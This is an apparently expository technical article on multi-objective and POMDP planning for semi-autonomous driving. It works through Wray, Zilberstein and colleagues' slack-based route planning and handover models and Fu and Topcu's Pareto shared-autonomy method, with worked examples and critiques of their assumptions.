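$$\eta=\max\Big\{0,\ (1-\gamma)\delta-\frac{R^{\max}-R^{\min}}{1-\gamma}\,d\Big\}.$$

Here $R^{\max}-R^{\min}$ is the range of the one-step rewards, and $d$ is the greatest distance from any possible belief to the nearest sampled belief.

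The correction can eliminate the local slack. If each road takes up to 60 seconds to drive, $\gamma=0.9$ and the slack is ten seconds, the local slack is $1-600d$ seconds, which falls to zero unless every possible belief lies within 1/600 of a sampled one. The tests used an average of five beliefs for each combination of position and controller, far too few to meet that condition. With zero local slack, the lower-ranked objective can only break ties. A designer who wants useful slack therefore has to sample many more beliefs or allow more slack than the proof supports.

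### Parts of ten cities

Both papers tested their planners on OpenStreetMap data for parts of the same ten American cities. The table gives the results for five of the cities. Run times are in seconds, and "GPU" means the program ran on a graphics processor, which can update many states at once.

| City | States, fatigue known | Ordinary processor | GPU | States, fatigue hidden | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
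| Chicago | 400 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 404 | 36.8 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 433.3 | 29.8 | 92 | 3.8 |
| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 273.5 | 37.8 | 380 | 25.5 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 11,480.9 | 393.2 | 2,228 | 2,425.0 |
| New York | 3,608 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 | 1,064 | 351.3 |

These maps are small. Each pair of intersections appears in four states, one for each combination of driver condition and controller, so New York's 3,608 states cover only about 900 pairs. Planning on the New York map took four and a half hours on an ordinary processor and just under nine minutes on the GPU, which is still a long time for a driver to wait after entering a destination.

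For New York, a planner that used a weighted sum of the objectives needed 14,522 seconds, only about 10 per cent less than one that ranked them. For Austin, however, ranking took more than four times as long as the weighted sum.

For the model with hidden fatigue, Wray and Zilberstein ran 500 planning steps on the GPU but only ten on the ordinary processor. After adjustment for that difference, the GPU was 195 to 585 times faster in the eight cities where they ran both. Part of this gain may come from the code, since the two programs stored their data differently.

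The routes changed as intended. In the streets north of Boston Common, the plan of Wray and colleagues has an attentive driver take a fairly direct route manually. If the driver is tired, the car takes a longer route that it can drive itself. This example shows that the ranking works on a real street map, but it doesn't measure the benefit. For hidden fatigue, Wray and Zilberstein report an expected time of 57.4 seconds in Austin and a penalty of 35.9 for failing to use the automation. They give no matching figures for zero slack, so we can't tell how much manual driving the slack avoided or how many seconds it added to the trip.

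### Safety doesn't come first

Zilberstein had proposed that a planner should first keep the system in live states and only then minimise cost. When the driver's fatigue is hidden, the planner ranks travel time first instead. Suppose the slack, the most travel time the planner can add to reduce fatigue, is ten seconds, and the main road takes 15 seconds longer than the back road. The planner chooses the back road even if the driver is certainly tired, because the main road exceeds the slack, however much it would reduce fatigue.

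The version with known fatigue comes closer to Zilberstein's proposal because it gives fatigue top priority once the driver is tired. But fatigue is only a proxy for danger in this model, where a tired driver never crashes or takes a wrong turn and fatigue only adds to a penalty. Neither version calculates the probability of reaching a dead end, so neither can be used to show that the system is strong in Zilberstein's sense.

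Transfers of control also always succeed in these plans. If the plan hands control to a tired driver at an intersection, the driver has control by the next road, whereas the 2016 model allows for failed attempts. A route with six handovers is therefore treated as no riskier than a route with one. This limits what the city tests can show about semi-autonomous driving, because a car that changes roads to spare its driver may have to hand over control more often.

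### Success against effort

In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) look for plans that balance the chance of completing a task against the effort of a human operator who can take over from the machine, without ranking one above the other.

The planner takes a task written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for describing how events must unfold over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In one test, a robot on a five-by-five grid has to avoid obstacles while either visiting region 1 and then region 2, or returning to region 3 forever. A travel cost can't easily express this task, because what counts as progress depends on where the robot has already been. The planner therefore converts the formula into an automaton, whose states record which parts of the task are done, and includes the automaton's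 current state in the state it plans over.

Because such a language is precise, a small slip can also seriously change what a formula requires. Fu and Topcu's printed formula for the obstacles has "always eventually not unsafe", where their description calls for "always not unsafe". Read literally, the printed formula lets the robot hit an obstacle as long as it always gets clear again later.

Their model has three parts:

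- $T_A$ gives the probabilities of what happens when the machine acts.
- $T_H$ gives them for the same task when the operator acts.
- $T_C$ gives the probability that the operator's attention moves from level $h$ to level $h'$ after an event $e$, such as a request to pay more attention.

Each change or continuation of attention has a cost in effort, and the operator can take over only at certain levels. This generalises the attention levels of Mouaddib and colleagues. When the machine takes action $a$ and sends request $e$, the probabilities multiply:

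$$T\big((s,h),(a,e),(s',h')\big)=T_A(s,a,s')\,T_C(h,e,h').$$

When the operator acts, $T_H$ replaces $T_A$. In the grid test, for example, the machine reaches the intended square on sand 65 per cent of the time and the operator 80 per cent. On pavement both reach it 95 per cent of the time, so the operator's effort brings no improvement.

### A robotic arm with two objects to move

In a smaller example from Fu and Topcu, a robotic arm has to put one small and one large object into a box. Working alone, it succeeds with the small object 85 per cent of the time and with the large one 50 per cent. When an operator controls it remotely, the rates are 95 and 75 per cent. The operator gives either no attention or full attention, and each step counts as 10 units of effort if it ends with full attention and 5 if it doesn't.

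The probability that the arm moves the small object while its request gains the operator's attention is 0.7225, which is 0.85 × 0.85. (One of the factors appears in the paper as 0.75, but then the product would be 0.6375.)

If a failed attempt leaves the object on the table, the arm will eventually finish the job with or without help, so the probability of success alone doesn't distinguish between the plans. Fu and Topcu therefore discount success by 0.98 per step, which makes an earlier finish worth more. In the plan that maximises discounted success, the arm starts on the small object while requesting the operator's attention, and the operator does everything once they are attentive. In the plan that minimises effort, the arm never asks for the operator.

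With a weight of 0.8 on success and 0.2 on effort, the plan is a compromise between the two. The system still requests the operator's help while the large object is on the table. When only the small object is left, it does not prompt the operator to pay attention. If the operator is already attentive, they make one attempt while the system prompts them to relax. The arm takes over if that attempt fails and their attention has dropped.

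The success rates explain this. The arm needs an average of 2 attempts for the large object and the operator needs 1.33, so the operator's help saves two thirds of an attempt. For the small object, the averages are 1.18 and 1.05, so help saves only about an eighth of an attempt.

### Finding the compromise

The compromise is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other plan does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Many plans usually meet this condition, and the weights determine which one is used.

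To find it, the planner first solves for each objective separately. This gives the best possible value of each, $U_i^{I}$, and the value it falls to under the plan that is best for the other, $U_i^{N}$. The planner then chooses the policy $f$ that minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls:

$$\min_f\ \max_{i=1,2}\ \lambda_i\big(U_i^{I}-U_i(f)\big),\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{w_i}{|U_i^{I}-U_i^{N}|}.$$

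A very small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls is added to break ties. Dividing by the difference between the best and worst values puts success and effort on the same scale, although success is a probability and effort is a cost.

Fu and Topcu prefer this formula to a plain weighted sum because it covers the range of compromises more evenly. Suppose there are only two basic plans, one with the greatest success and one with the least effort. A weighted sum switches abruptly from one to the other as the weights change. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their formula instead gives a policy that uses the low-effort plan with probability 0.2, since both weighted shortfalls are then 0.16. In the grid test, all the resulting policies involved chance in this way.

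Some tasks never end, such as returning to region 3 forever, so the operator's effort continues too. The planner first finds the groups of states in which the robot can stay and keep satisfying the formula, and works out the least effort needed to do so. It then adds the effort of reaching such a group and balances the total against the discounted chance of getting there.

Fu and Topcu acknowledge that the operator in their model performs equally well whether fresh, bored or tired. They suggest using a separate version of $T_H$ for each mental state, and expect the same planning method to work. They also assume that all three parts of the model are known, but in practice these would have to be estimated from experiments with real operators.

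### What the designer has to decide

Miura and colleagues compare what the main ways of handling several objectives require:

| Method | What someone has to choose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking with slack | An order, and a permitted loss for each objective except the last | The order must be clear |
| Hard limits on costs | A maximum for each limited cost | There may be no plan that meets them all |
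| Weighted sum | An exchange rate between objectives | The right rate is hard to find, and a poor one can cause unexpected behaviour |
| Pareto set | One plan from the finished set | The set may be too large to present |

A hard limit can rule out every plan. If a designer requires the car to arrive within 20 minutes and the fastest route takes 22, no plan meets the limit. Ranking with slack avoids this by setting the limit relative to the fastest route, so there is always a plan if the destination is reachable. Miura and colleagues prove this for stochastic shortest path problems, provided that any policy that might never arrive has an infinite cost on the top-ranked objective.

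Slack is also easier to discuss with the driver. Most people can answer "How much longer may the trip take if the car does more of the driving?", but it is less clear how they would interpret a weight of 0.8 on success. Fu and Topcu's method, however, lets the designer state a complicated task directly, including safety conditions. Its trade-off applies to the task as a whole, so a plan may accept a higher chance of hitting an obstacle to reduce the operator's work. A designer who wants safety to come first would have to remove it from that trade-off and rank it above effort.

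The same setting can also have different effects on different trips. Suppose help from the operator raises the discounted chance of success from 0.90 to 0.99 on one task and from 0.980 to 0.981 on another. Because the formula divides by the size of the improvement, the planner may require as much effort for the second improvement as for the first. Similarly, ten seconds of slack is a noticeable delay on a two-minute drive but leaves very little room for a detour on a two-hour one.

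## The handover itself, second by second

The route planners of 2015 give control to the driver at an intersection and assume that the driver takes it. In their 2016 model, Wray and colleagues drop that assumption and plan the handover, which lasts a matter of seconds, as a separate problem. The car has a fixed time in which to get the driver driving. Each second, it can send a message such as a light or an alarm, send no message, or abandon the attempt and pull over. A separate planner chooses the route, and the only information it needs about the handover is how often an attempt ends in each possible way.

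The car can only infer from a camera or a similar sensor whether the driver is paying attention, so the model is a POMDP.

### What goes into the model

A designer has to specify eight things:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | The possible states of the human | Attentive, distracted |
| $M$ | The messages, including silence ($\varnothing$) | Light, alarm, silence |
| $O$ | The sensor's possible observations | The camera reads "distracted" |
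| $\tau$ | The length of the time window | Ten seconds |
| $P_h(h,m,t,h')$ | Probability that the human's state changes from $h$ to $h'$ | An alarm makes a reader look up |
| $P_c(h,m,t)$ | Probability that control passes in this second | The driver takes the wheel |
| $P_o(h,o)$ | Probability of observation $o$ when the human is in state $h$ | The camera is right 80% of the time |
| $C(h,m,t)$ | Cost of sending message $m$ | The driver's annoyance |

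In these functions, $t$ is the number of seconds since the last message, which allows for delayed effects. If a driver needs three seconds to put a book down, they are more likely to respond to an alarm that started three seconds ago than to one that has just started. A designer can also penalize an alarm more heavily when it comes straight after another one.

The planner's state has four parts, $\langle t,h,m,t_m\rangle$: the seconds left, the driver's state, the last message, and the seconds since that message. For example, ⟨4, distracted, light, 2⟩ means that four seconds are left, the driver is distracted, and the car showed a light two seconds ago. A ten-second window with two driver states and three messages gives about 600 states. The attempt can also end in one of three results. *Success* means control has passed. *Abort* means the car has ended the attempt and pulled over. *Failure*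 means time has run out with the car still in control and about to enter a road it can't drive.

Suppose the car sounds an alarm in the state ⟨4, distracted, light, 2⟩. With probability $P_c(\text{distracted},\text{light},2)$ the driver takes control in that second, and the attempt ends in success. Otherwise the clock drops to 3, the driver's state may change, and the car records that it sounded an alarm 0 seconds ago. The probability of continuing with the driver in state $h'$ is

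$$\big(1-P_c(h,m,t_m)\big)\,P_h(h,m,t_m,h').$$

Both factors depend on the light that was already on, so the new alarm first has an effect one second later. If the car sends no new message, the same formula applies, but the light remains the last message and its age goes up by one. At $t=0$ there is no next second, so any action except aborting leads to success with probability $P_c$ and to failure otherwise.

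After each second, the car updates its belief about the driver using the sensor reading and the fact that the driver has not taken over. The lack of a takeover is evidence because a driver who ignores an alarm is probably inattentive.

The planner maximises reward, which here consists entirely of costs:

| Situation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Sending a message | $C(h,m,t)$ |
| Staying quiet for a second | $\varepsilon$, an arbitrarily small amount |
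| Aborting with time left | $C^*$, a large penalty |
| Aborting when $t=0$ | 0 |
| Each second after failure | $C^*$, forever |
| Each second after success or an abort | 0 |

The penalty for aborting early keeps the car from pulling over at the first sign of trouble.

### A light or an alarm

Wray and colleagues want messages that the driver will notice but that won't make the driver dislike the system. A continuous alarm works well but is unpleasant. A blinking light is less annoying, but it is easier to miss.

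Experiments support the claim about lights. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites two studies in which takeovers were worst when the warning was only visual. *Using Multimodal Displays to Signify Critical Handovers of Control to Distracted Autonomous Car Drivers* (Politis, Brewster and Pollick, 2017) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which drivers playing a game on a tablet often missed warnings on the simulator's screen.

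The evidence on annoyance is more mixed. *Language-based multimodal displays for the handover of control in autonomous cars* (2015) tested every combination of sound, vibration and visual warnings and found that people rated them as not very annoying overall. In a survey of 1,692 people, *Take-over requests in highly automated driving* found that a combination of signals was the most popular choice in very urgent situations. So people may tolerate an alarm better when they can see the need for it. The cost function doesn't include the time left, so within one handover the penalty for an alarm is the same with ten seconds to go as with one. A designer can account for urgency by defining a separate handover problem, with a lower alarm penalty, for urgent situations.

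To see how much effect the choice of message has, take an invented example. The car believes with probability 0.8 that the driver is distracted, and the driver's state stays fixed. In each second, an alarm gets an attentive driver to take control with probability 0.6 and a distracted driver with probability 0.4. For a light, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. (To keep the arithmetic short, each message can work in the second in which the car sends it.)

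| Messages | Success if attentive | Success if distracted | Success at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lights | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.254 |
| Four lights | 0.760 | 0.344 | 0.427 |
| Two alarms | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Four alarms | 0.974 | 0.870 | 0.891 |

Two alarms both fail to alert a distracted driver with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they succeed with probability 0.64. The last column is the weighted average, which for two alarms is 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.68. If the driver has not taken over by the end, the car aborts and stops at the roadside. This happens 32 per cent of the time with two alarms, about 75 per cent with two lights and 11 per cent with four alarms.

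The figure for four alarms is probably too optimistic for real drivers, because the calculation makes the chance of responding each second independent of earlier misses. A driver wearing headphones who has missed two alarms will probably miss the next two. The model can account for this with a third human state, "can't hear", in which an alarm has no effect. If 5 per cent of drivers are in that state, four alarms succeed at most 85 per cent of the time.

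### Why the attempt never ends in failure

Wray and colleagues prove that a car following the optimal policy never reaches the failure state. In plain steps:

1. The car can enter failure only from a state with $t=0$, and only by doing something other than aborting.
2. The car always knows when $t=0$. It knows the length of the window at the start, and the clock drops by exactly one each second. Only the driver's state is hidden.
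3. If the car aborts at $t=0$, it pays nothing then and nothing afterwards, so the value of aborting is 0.
4. If it does anything else at $t=0$, it pays at least $\varepsilon$ at once. It may then succeed, which brings no further cost, or fail, which costs $C^*$ every second forever.
5. Anything other than aborting is therefore worth less than 0, so the optimal policy aborts and never enters failure.

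To write step 4 as a formula, let $c$ be the immediate cost of the action, $p$ the probability that the driver takes control in that second, averaged over the car's belief, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The value of not aborting is

$$-c-(1-p)\,\frac{\gamma\,C^*}{1-\gamma},$$

which is negative for every $p$. It is negative even when $p=1$, because $c$ is at least $\varepsilon$. The car thus pulls over at the deadline even if it is certain that the driver would take the wheel in that very second.

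The comparison also has the same result for every belief about the driver, which is convenient because Wray's team again used a solver that samples beliefs.

### A stop has to cost something

Neither a successful handover nor aborting with a stop at the deadline incurs any further penalty, so the planner has no reason to prefer the handover. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the penalty for a light is 1, staying quiet for ten seconds and then pulling over incurs a penalty of only 0.1. Taken literally, the reward therefore makes it optimal never to alert the driver.

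Wray and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they describe a car that notifies its driver more and more persistently. They also built a simulator, a real car facing three large projectors, in which the system requests a handover from a person who is reading. Presumably the working program penalized stopping. The route planner counts time lost at the roadside, but the handover policy is computed beforehand and doesn't include that time.

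Adding a penalty $K$ for a stop at the deadline fixes this. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a light, 5 for an alarm and zero for silence, and the car has the same two seconds as before. It incurs the penalty for the second message only if the first one doesn't work.

| Plan | Chance of a stop | Average cost of messages | Total, $K=10$ | Total, $K=14$ | Total, $K=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 30.0 |
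| Light, light | 0.746 | 1.86 | **9.3** | 12.3 | 24.2 |
| Light, alarm | 0.488 | 5.30 | 10.2 | **12.1** | 19.9 |
| Alarm, alarm | 0.320 | 7.80 | 11.0 | 12.3 | **17.4** |

The car should show only the light when a stop is a minor nuisance, and sound the alarm from the start when a stop is bad enough. In between, it should start with the light and escalate if needed, because the light sometimes makes the alarm unnecessary. With these numbers, escalation is best only in a narrow range, when the penalty for a stop is between about 13.3 and 14.9.

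Knowing the driver's state wouldn't change the last message here, because the alarm is better than the light by 0.3 for either kind of driver and carries the same penalty for both. Suppose instead that an alarm has a penalty of 7 when it startles a driver who is already watching the road, and 4.5 when the driver is distracted. With one second left and $K=14$, the extra 0.3 is worth 4.2, which is more than the alarm's added penalty over the light for a distracted driver (3.5) but less than for an attentive one (6). The car should use the alarm if its estimated probability that the driver is distracted is above 0.72. At 0.8 it sounds the alarm, but one "attentive" reading from a camera that is right 80 per cent of the time would lower the estimate to 0.5 and switch the choice to the light.

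Adding a penalty for stopping also weakens the proof. At the deadline, the planner now compares the stopping penalty $K$ with $c+(1-p)F$, where $c$ is the penalty for an alarm, $p$ is the probability that the driver responds, and $F$ is the total penalty for a failure. With $K=14$, $c=5$ and $F=1{,}000$, the car will sound one more alarm instead of stopping if the model puts $p$ above 0.991. No driver in the example is that reliable, but an overconfident designer could easily put one in the model. A safer fix is to allow any stopping penalty but make aborting the only action available at $t=0$.

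### The guarantee doesn't depend on the driver

In the original version, the proof uses no facts about drivers. The car still pulls over when the clock reaches zero, even if the model gives distracted drivers a 0.99 probability of responding to an alarm each second and the true figure is 0.1. It also pulls over if the driver has fainted and will never respond. This guarantee is stronger than Zilberstein's 2015 definition of a strong system, which requires people to act eventually, but the car still needs someone to drive it home.

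A bad model of drivers makes the predictions badly wrong. With the figures above, the model predicts that two alarms will succeed with a distracted driver 99.99 per cent of the time, but they succeed only 19 per cent of the time. The route planner would choose roads based on the prediction of an easy handover, and about four in five attempts would end with the car parked at the side of the road.

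Wray and colleagues specify what the probabilities mean, but a designer has to find their values. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) describes a later POMDP in which the chance of a takeover is fitted to data. It models drivers who decide for themselves whether to step in as the car approaches a hazard, rather than drivers responding to an alarm. Its predictions were better when they accounted for how much the driver trusted the car. Trust could also be one of the human states in the handover model, but the designer would then have another hidden quantity to estimate.

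The proof holds only if the car's estimate of the time remaining is correct. If the map puts the end of the drivable road 200 metres too far ahead, the car aborts too late, however well it models the driver. The proof also depends on the abort working, and Wray's team assume that the process "can always be aborted safely".

### A stop takes time, and a place to stop

In the model, an abort takes effect immediately, and the optimal policy may use it when no seconds remain. A real car travelling at 100 km/h and braking gently, at 2 m/s², needs about 14 seconds and 190 metres to stop. If it starts braking only at the end of the stretch it can drive itself, it will stop about 190 metres beyond that point.

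A designer can allow for this by moving the deadline to the last moment when the car can start braking and still stop in time. But this leaves less time for messages to the driver. At full speed the car covers the 190 metres it needs for braking in about seven seconds, so a car nine seconds from the end of the drivable road has only two seconds left for alarms. In the example, alarms succeed about 99 per cent of the time when they have nine seconds, and 68 per cent when they have two.

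A real car can slow down while it requests a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, describes a system that does both. Wray's model has no such action. In the model, aborting ends the attempt, so a driver who reaches for the wheel while the car is braking is too late. Adding an action to slow down and keep requesting a takeover would fix this, but the planner would then have to track the car's speed, since the time left would depend on it.

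Where the car stops also matters. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that stopping doesn't necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that the choice of how to stop must take the car's surroundings into account. *Automated vehicles* (2026) recommends ending even a stop on the hard shoulder as quickly as possible, because it may not stay safe as traffic changes. A car that has stopped in its lane because it reached the limit of where it can drive itself is in a worse position, since someone must decide whether moving it slowly to the shoulder is too risky.

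*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public records of automated vehicles whose fallback stops blocked traffic or got in the way of emergency services. These records can show that such problems happen, but not how often stops go wrong.

The model of the driver matters for safety if stops sometimes go wrong. Suppose one stop in a hundred leads to a dangerous situation. In the example, the car stops after 32 per cent of attempts with two alarms, so about 0.3 per cent of attempts end dangerously. With two lights, the figure is about 0.7 per cent. The policy most likely to get a response is then also the safer one, at least until the driver starts driving. A designer can't tell which policy that is without knowing how drivers respond.

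### Handing control to the car

The same model covers a transfer from the driver to the car. Suppose the driver turns off the back road onto a motorway that the car can handle. The messages still go to the driver, but now the car uses them to offer to take over, and $P_c$ is the probability that the driver accepts and lets go. The hidden state might be whether the driver is free to consider the offer or busy merging into traffic. Wray and colleagues expect designers to write a separate problem for each kind of situation, such as the vehicle taking control on a motorway bend or a human taking it on a quiet suburban street.

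The model's costs are less suitable when control passes from the driver to the car. If the driver ignores the car's offer to take over, no harm is done, because the driver is still driving. In the model, however, an attempt that runs out of time without a transfer is a failure and incurs the cost $C^*$ forever. The optimal policy avoids this by aborting at the deadline, and an abort in either direction leaves the car parked at the roadside. Drivers would not accept a car that pulls over because they prefer to drive, so an expired offer in this direction should lapse at no cost.

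### A driver who takes over without being ready

In the example, two alarms lead to a successful handover with probability 0.68. An attentive driver accounts for 0.168 of this and a distracted driver for 0.512, so the driver who takes over is distracted in 75 per cent of successful handovers. With four alarms the share rises to 78 per cent, because the extra handovers are mostly to distracted drivers who missed the earlier alarms.

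The reward is the same for all of these handovers. Success is a single end state that doesn't record the driver's condition, so the planner can't penalize a handover for the condition the driver was in. The planning problem ends there, even though the dangerous part may be about to begin for the driver.

*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), a simulator study that Zilberstein co-wrote, found that drivers who had been driving all along detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than drivers who got control back four seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. Every one of those handovers would count as a success in the model. The gap between having control and being ready to use it can be even wider. Politis and colleagues report that some of the drivers who missed the visual warnings during their game didn't know they had control at all.

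One remedy is to let the car refuse. Suppose it checks its camera when the driver takes the wheel, and if the reading is "distracted", it keeps control and pulls over. With a camera that is right 80 per cent of the time, the results for two alarms change as follows:

| | Attentive driver takes over | Distracted driver takes over | Car stops | Share of takeovers by a distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
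| No refusal | 0.168 | 0.512 | 0.320 | 75% |
| Refusal on a "distracted" reading | 0.134 | 0.102 | 0.763 | 43% |

Refusing the transfer prevents four fifths of the handovers to a distracted driver, but the car then stops after three out of four attempts. The car also refuses a fifth of the attentive drivers who respond. Whether this is an improvement depends on how dangerous a stop is compared with a handover to a distracted driver, and the model doesn't estimate either risk. A Level 3 system can't refuse the transfer, because it has to disengage as soon as the driver wants it to.

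It would be better to reduce the number of distracted drivers than to refuse them control. The planner can work towards this by using $P_h$, the probability that a message changes the driver's state. Suppose that a gentle chime well before the alarms makes half of the distracted drivers attentive. The belief that the driver is distracted falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and two alarms then succeed with probability 0.76. The share of successful handovers that go to a distracted driver falls from 75 to 34 per cent. The current reward counts only the modest rise in the success rate. If it also penalised handing control to a distracted driver, the planner would have a much stronger reason to start early. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes similar research, in which the timing of the request depends on the traffic and on how ready the driver is.

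The transfer can also be gradual. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) describes a system in which the car and driver share control, with the driver's share depending on the time elapsed and how closely the driver is following the intended path. In lane-change tests with a human driver, this led to smaller deviations from the path and less effort for the driver than conventional strategies. Wray's model can't represent such a transition because exactly one actor is in control at any time. To model it, a designer would have to replace the single probability $P_c$ with a level of control that rises over several seconds, and decide what the car does if the driver's steering gets worse halfway through.

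## Handover built into the route plan

A long road before a turn-off gives the car time for more alarms, so the driver is more likely to have taken the wheel by the turn-off. The upper level of Wray and colleagues' 2016 model takes this into account when it chooses a route. It minimises expected travel time, much as a navigation system does, but includes the expected time spent at the roadside when a handover fails.

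### Who drives the next road

They define a semi-autonomous system by seven things:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | Actors | Human, car, parked |
| $S$ | States | A junction, and who has control there |
| $A$ | Actions | The next road, and who should have control at its far end |
| $T$ | Transition probabilities | Where the car ends up, and under whose control |
| $C$ | Cost | Seconds spent on the road |
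| $G$ | Goal states | The destination, with the human in control |
| $L$ | Live states | States in which whoever has control is able to act |

The actor called *parked* represents a car waiting safely at the roadside with nobody in control. Including it lets the planner treat an aborted handover as another change of control. Every trip begins and ends with the human in control, so a trip with any automated driving needs at least two handovers, one to the car and one back.

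The planner makes a decision at each junction. An action might be "take the main road to junction B, with the human in control by the time we get there". Write $v$ for the present junction, $i$ for the actor in control, $d$ for the chosen road and $\hat\imath$ for the actor who should have control next. The probability of arriving at junction $v'$ with actor $i'$ in control is

$$T=\begin{cases}T_i(v,d,v') & \text{if } i=\hat\imath=i'\\[2pt] T_i(v,d,v')\;\rho(\langle v,i\rangle,\hat\imath,i') & \text{if } i\neq\hat\imath\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

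$T_i$ describes what happens when actor $i$ drives. A human who takes a road always reaches the other end. So does the car on a road it can drive, but if it takes any other road it goes to a special failure point that no road leaves. A parked car stays where it is. The control transfer function $\rho$ gives the probability of each actor having control after an attempted transfer. (It has nothing to do with the answer rate $\rho$ in Friday's formula.)

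The first line covers a road with no transfer. In the second, the current actor drives the road while the transfer is under way, so the two probabilities multiply. The third line rules out any change of control that the plan didn't request.

This rule means the planner has to look ahead. Suppose the back road to the village starts at junction B. If the car still has control at B, it will drive the back road too, so a request made at B comes too late. The handover has to happen on the main road into B.

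### Where ρ comes from

The time window for a handover is the driving time of the road on which it happens, rounded down to whole seconds. Wray and colleagues solve the second-by-second handover problem for a window of that length, then run the resulting policy many times against a simulated driver and count the outcomes. If 680 of 1,000 runs succeed and 320 are aborted, the probability $\rho$ is 0.68 that the human ends up in control and 0.32 that the car ends up parked. A failure would leave the car in control, but the optimal handover policy never fails, so that probability is zero.

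Because the window is tied to a road, it opens 20 minutes before the exit on a 20-minute motorway stretch. If the driver takes the wheel three seconds later, the route model still has the car driving itself to the end of the stretch. A designer can largely avoid this by adding a point to the map about a minute before the exit.

An early request is harder to use well. If a handover attempt runs out of time, the car parks, even if it could drive the next road itself. In the model, only the human can then get it moving again. This rules out two plans that seem sensible. In one, the car asks early, drives on if nobody answers and asks again later. In the other, it asks the driver to take over for a short cut and, if there is no response, takes the long way round on main roads. Both would become possible if an unanswered request could lapse wherever the car can drive the next road itself.

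### A longer route that is quicker on average

The handover probabilities from the earlier example with alarms are enough to compare two routes. Two alarms get the driver to take over with probability 0.68, and four alarms with probability 0.891. The car is driving, and on either route the human has to drive the last part. The short route takes 15 minutes, but the road before the turn-off leaves time for only two alarms. The other takes 15.5 minutes and leaves time for four. If the handover doesn't work, the car parks and tries again. Each retry costs 2 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.68, so the car needs 1/0.68 retries on average, or 2.94 minutes. The expected times are

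$$15+0.32\times 2.94=15.94\qquad\text{and}\qquad 15.5+0.109\times 2.94=15.82.$$

The planner should choose the longer route, which is faster by only about seven seconds. An ordinary navigation system would choose the shorter one, and so would the route planners of 2015, since they assume that every handover works. The result depends on how long a stop lasts. If a retry adds less than about 1.6 minutes, the shorter route is faster.

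The comparison is also sensitive to errors in $\rho$. If the designer estimates $\rho$ for the short route from 100 simulated handovers, about one time in six 73 or more of them will succeed by chance, and the planner will choose the wrong route. With 10,000 runs this almost never happens, and the designer can do them all before the trip. More runs don't help if the simulated driver responds differently from the real one.

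### Why there are two levels

A designer could instead use one model that includes the seconds left, the last message and the driver's hidden state at every junction. Wray and colleagues calculate that for Pittsburgh, the smallest map in their tests, this would multiply the number of states by 387, from 198 to about 76,000. Planning the whole route would also become a POMDP, which is much harder to solve than a shortest path problem.

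Splitting the problem works because a handover depends on how much time is left and on driving conditions, such as whether the road is straight or the traffic fast, and has little to do with the destination. A designer can therefore solve a modest number of handover problems in advance and reuse the results on any map. The route planner treats each handover as a single step with a few possible results.

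The drawback is that each level ignores some of what the other considers. A stop may delay the driver by two minutes on one trip and make them miss a flight on another, but the car follows the same precomputed handover policy on both. The route planner considers only time, so it rates a route on which the car has to sound the alarm at six turn-offs the same as one with six gentle lights, if the travel times and success rates are equal.

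Ten years later, planning the two together is still an open problem. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) lists joint policies for interaction and driving as one of three research priorities. Under such a policy, the car would evaluate asking the driver a question together with what it must do while waiting for the answer. Feng proposes comparing joint policies with separately designed ones that have the same sensors and amount of time. The comparison would count unnecessary interruptions, missed chances to prepare the driver, and control failures after the car wrongly judged the driver ready. Without it, it is hard to say how much the two-level design loses.

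### The proof that the system is strong

Whether a state is live depends on the *actor capability function* $\psi$, which lists the actors able to act at each junction:

- If the car can drive at least one of the roads that leave the junction, the list is human, car and parked.
- If it can't drive any of them, the list is human and parked.
- At the failure point, the list is empty.

A state $\langle v,i\rangle$ is live if $i$ is in $\psi(v)$. So the car is in a live state at a junction where the only road it can drive leads away from the destination, but not at the start of a straight country lane that isn't on its detailed map.

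Wray and colleagues call a policy strong if every trip that starts in a live state stays in live states, whatever happens by chance along the way. The system is strong if an optimal policy has this property. If it holds for only some starting states, the system is *conditionally strong*. The proof for the car goes as follows:

1. **A state that isn't live is a dead end.** If the car has control at a junction where it can't drive any of the roads, every action takes it to the failure point, and nothing leads out of there. The goal itself is live, because the human has control.
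2. **A driving human can reach the goal.** The map connects every junction to every other, so there is always a route.
3. **A parked car can reach the goal.** It can keep asking. Each attempt has some chance of success, so with enough attempts the human will take over with probability 1, and step 2 applies.
4. **A car driving itself from a live state can reach the goal.** At least one drivable road leaves the junction. The car can take it and request a handover on the way. Since the handover policy never ends in failure, the human has control at the next junction or the car is parked there, and steps 2 and 3 cover both.
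5. **The optimal policy therefore stays live.** From every live state, some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. A policy that might enter a dead end has infinite expected cost, so it can't be optimal.

If a handover could fail even once in a thousand attempts, a car on the last drivable road before the village would have no plan that was certain to reach the village. A trip could still be safe if the driver never let the car drive, so the system would be conditionally strong at best.

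In the model, a car that has set off down a road it can't drive ends up at the failure point even if the driver takes over on the way. This is pessimistic, because in reality an alert driver could often prevent the failure.

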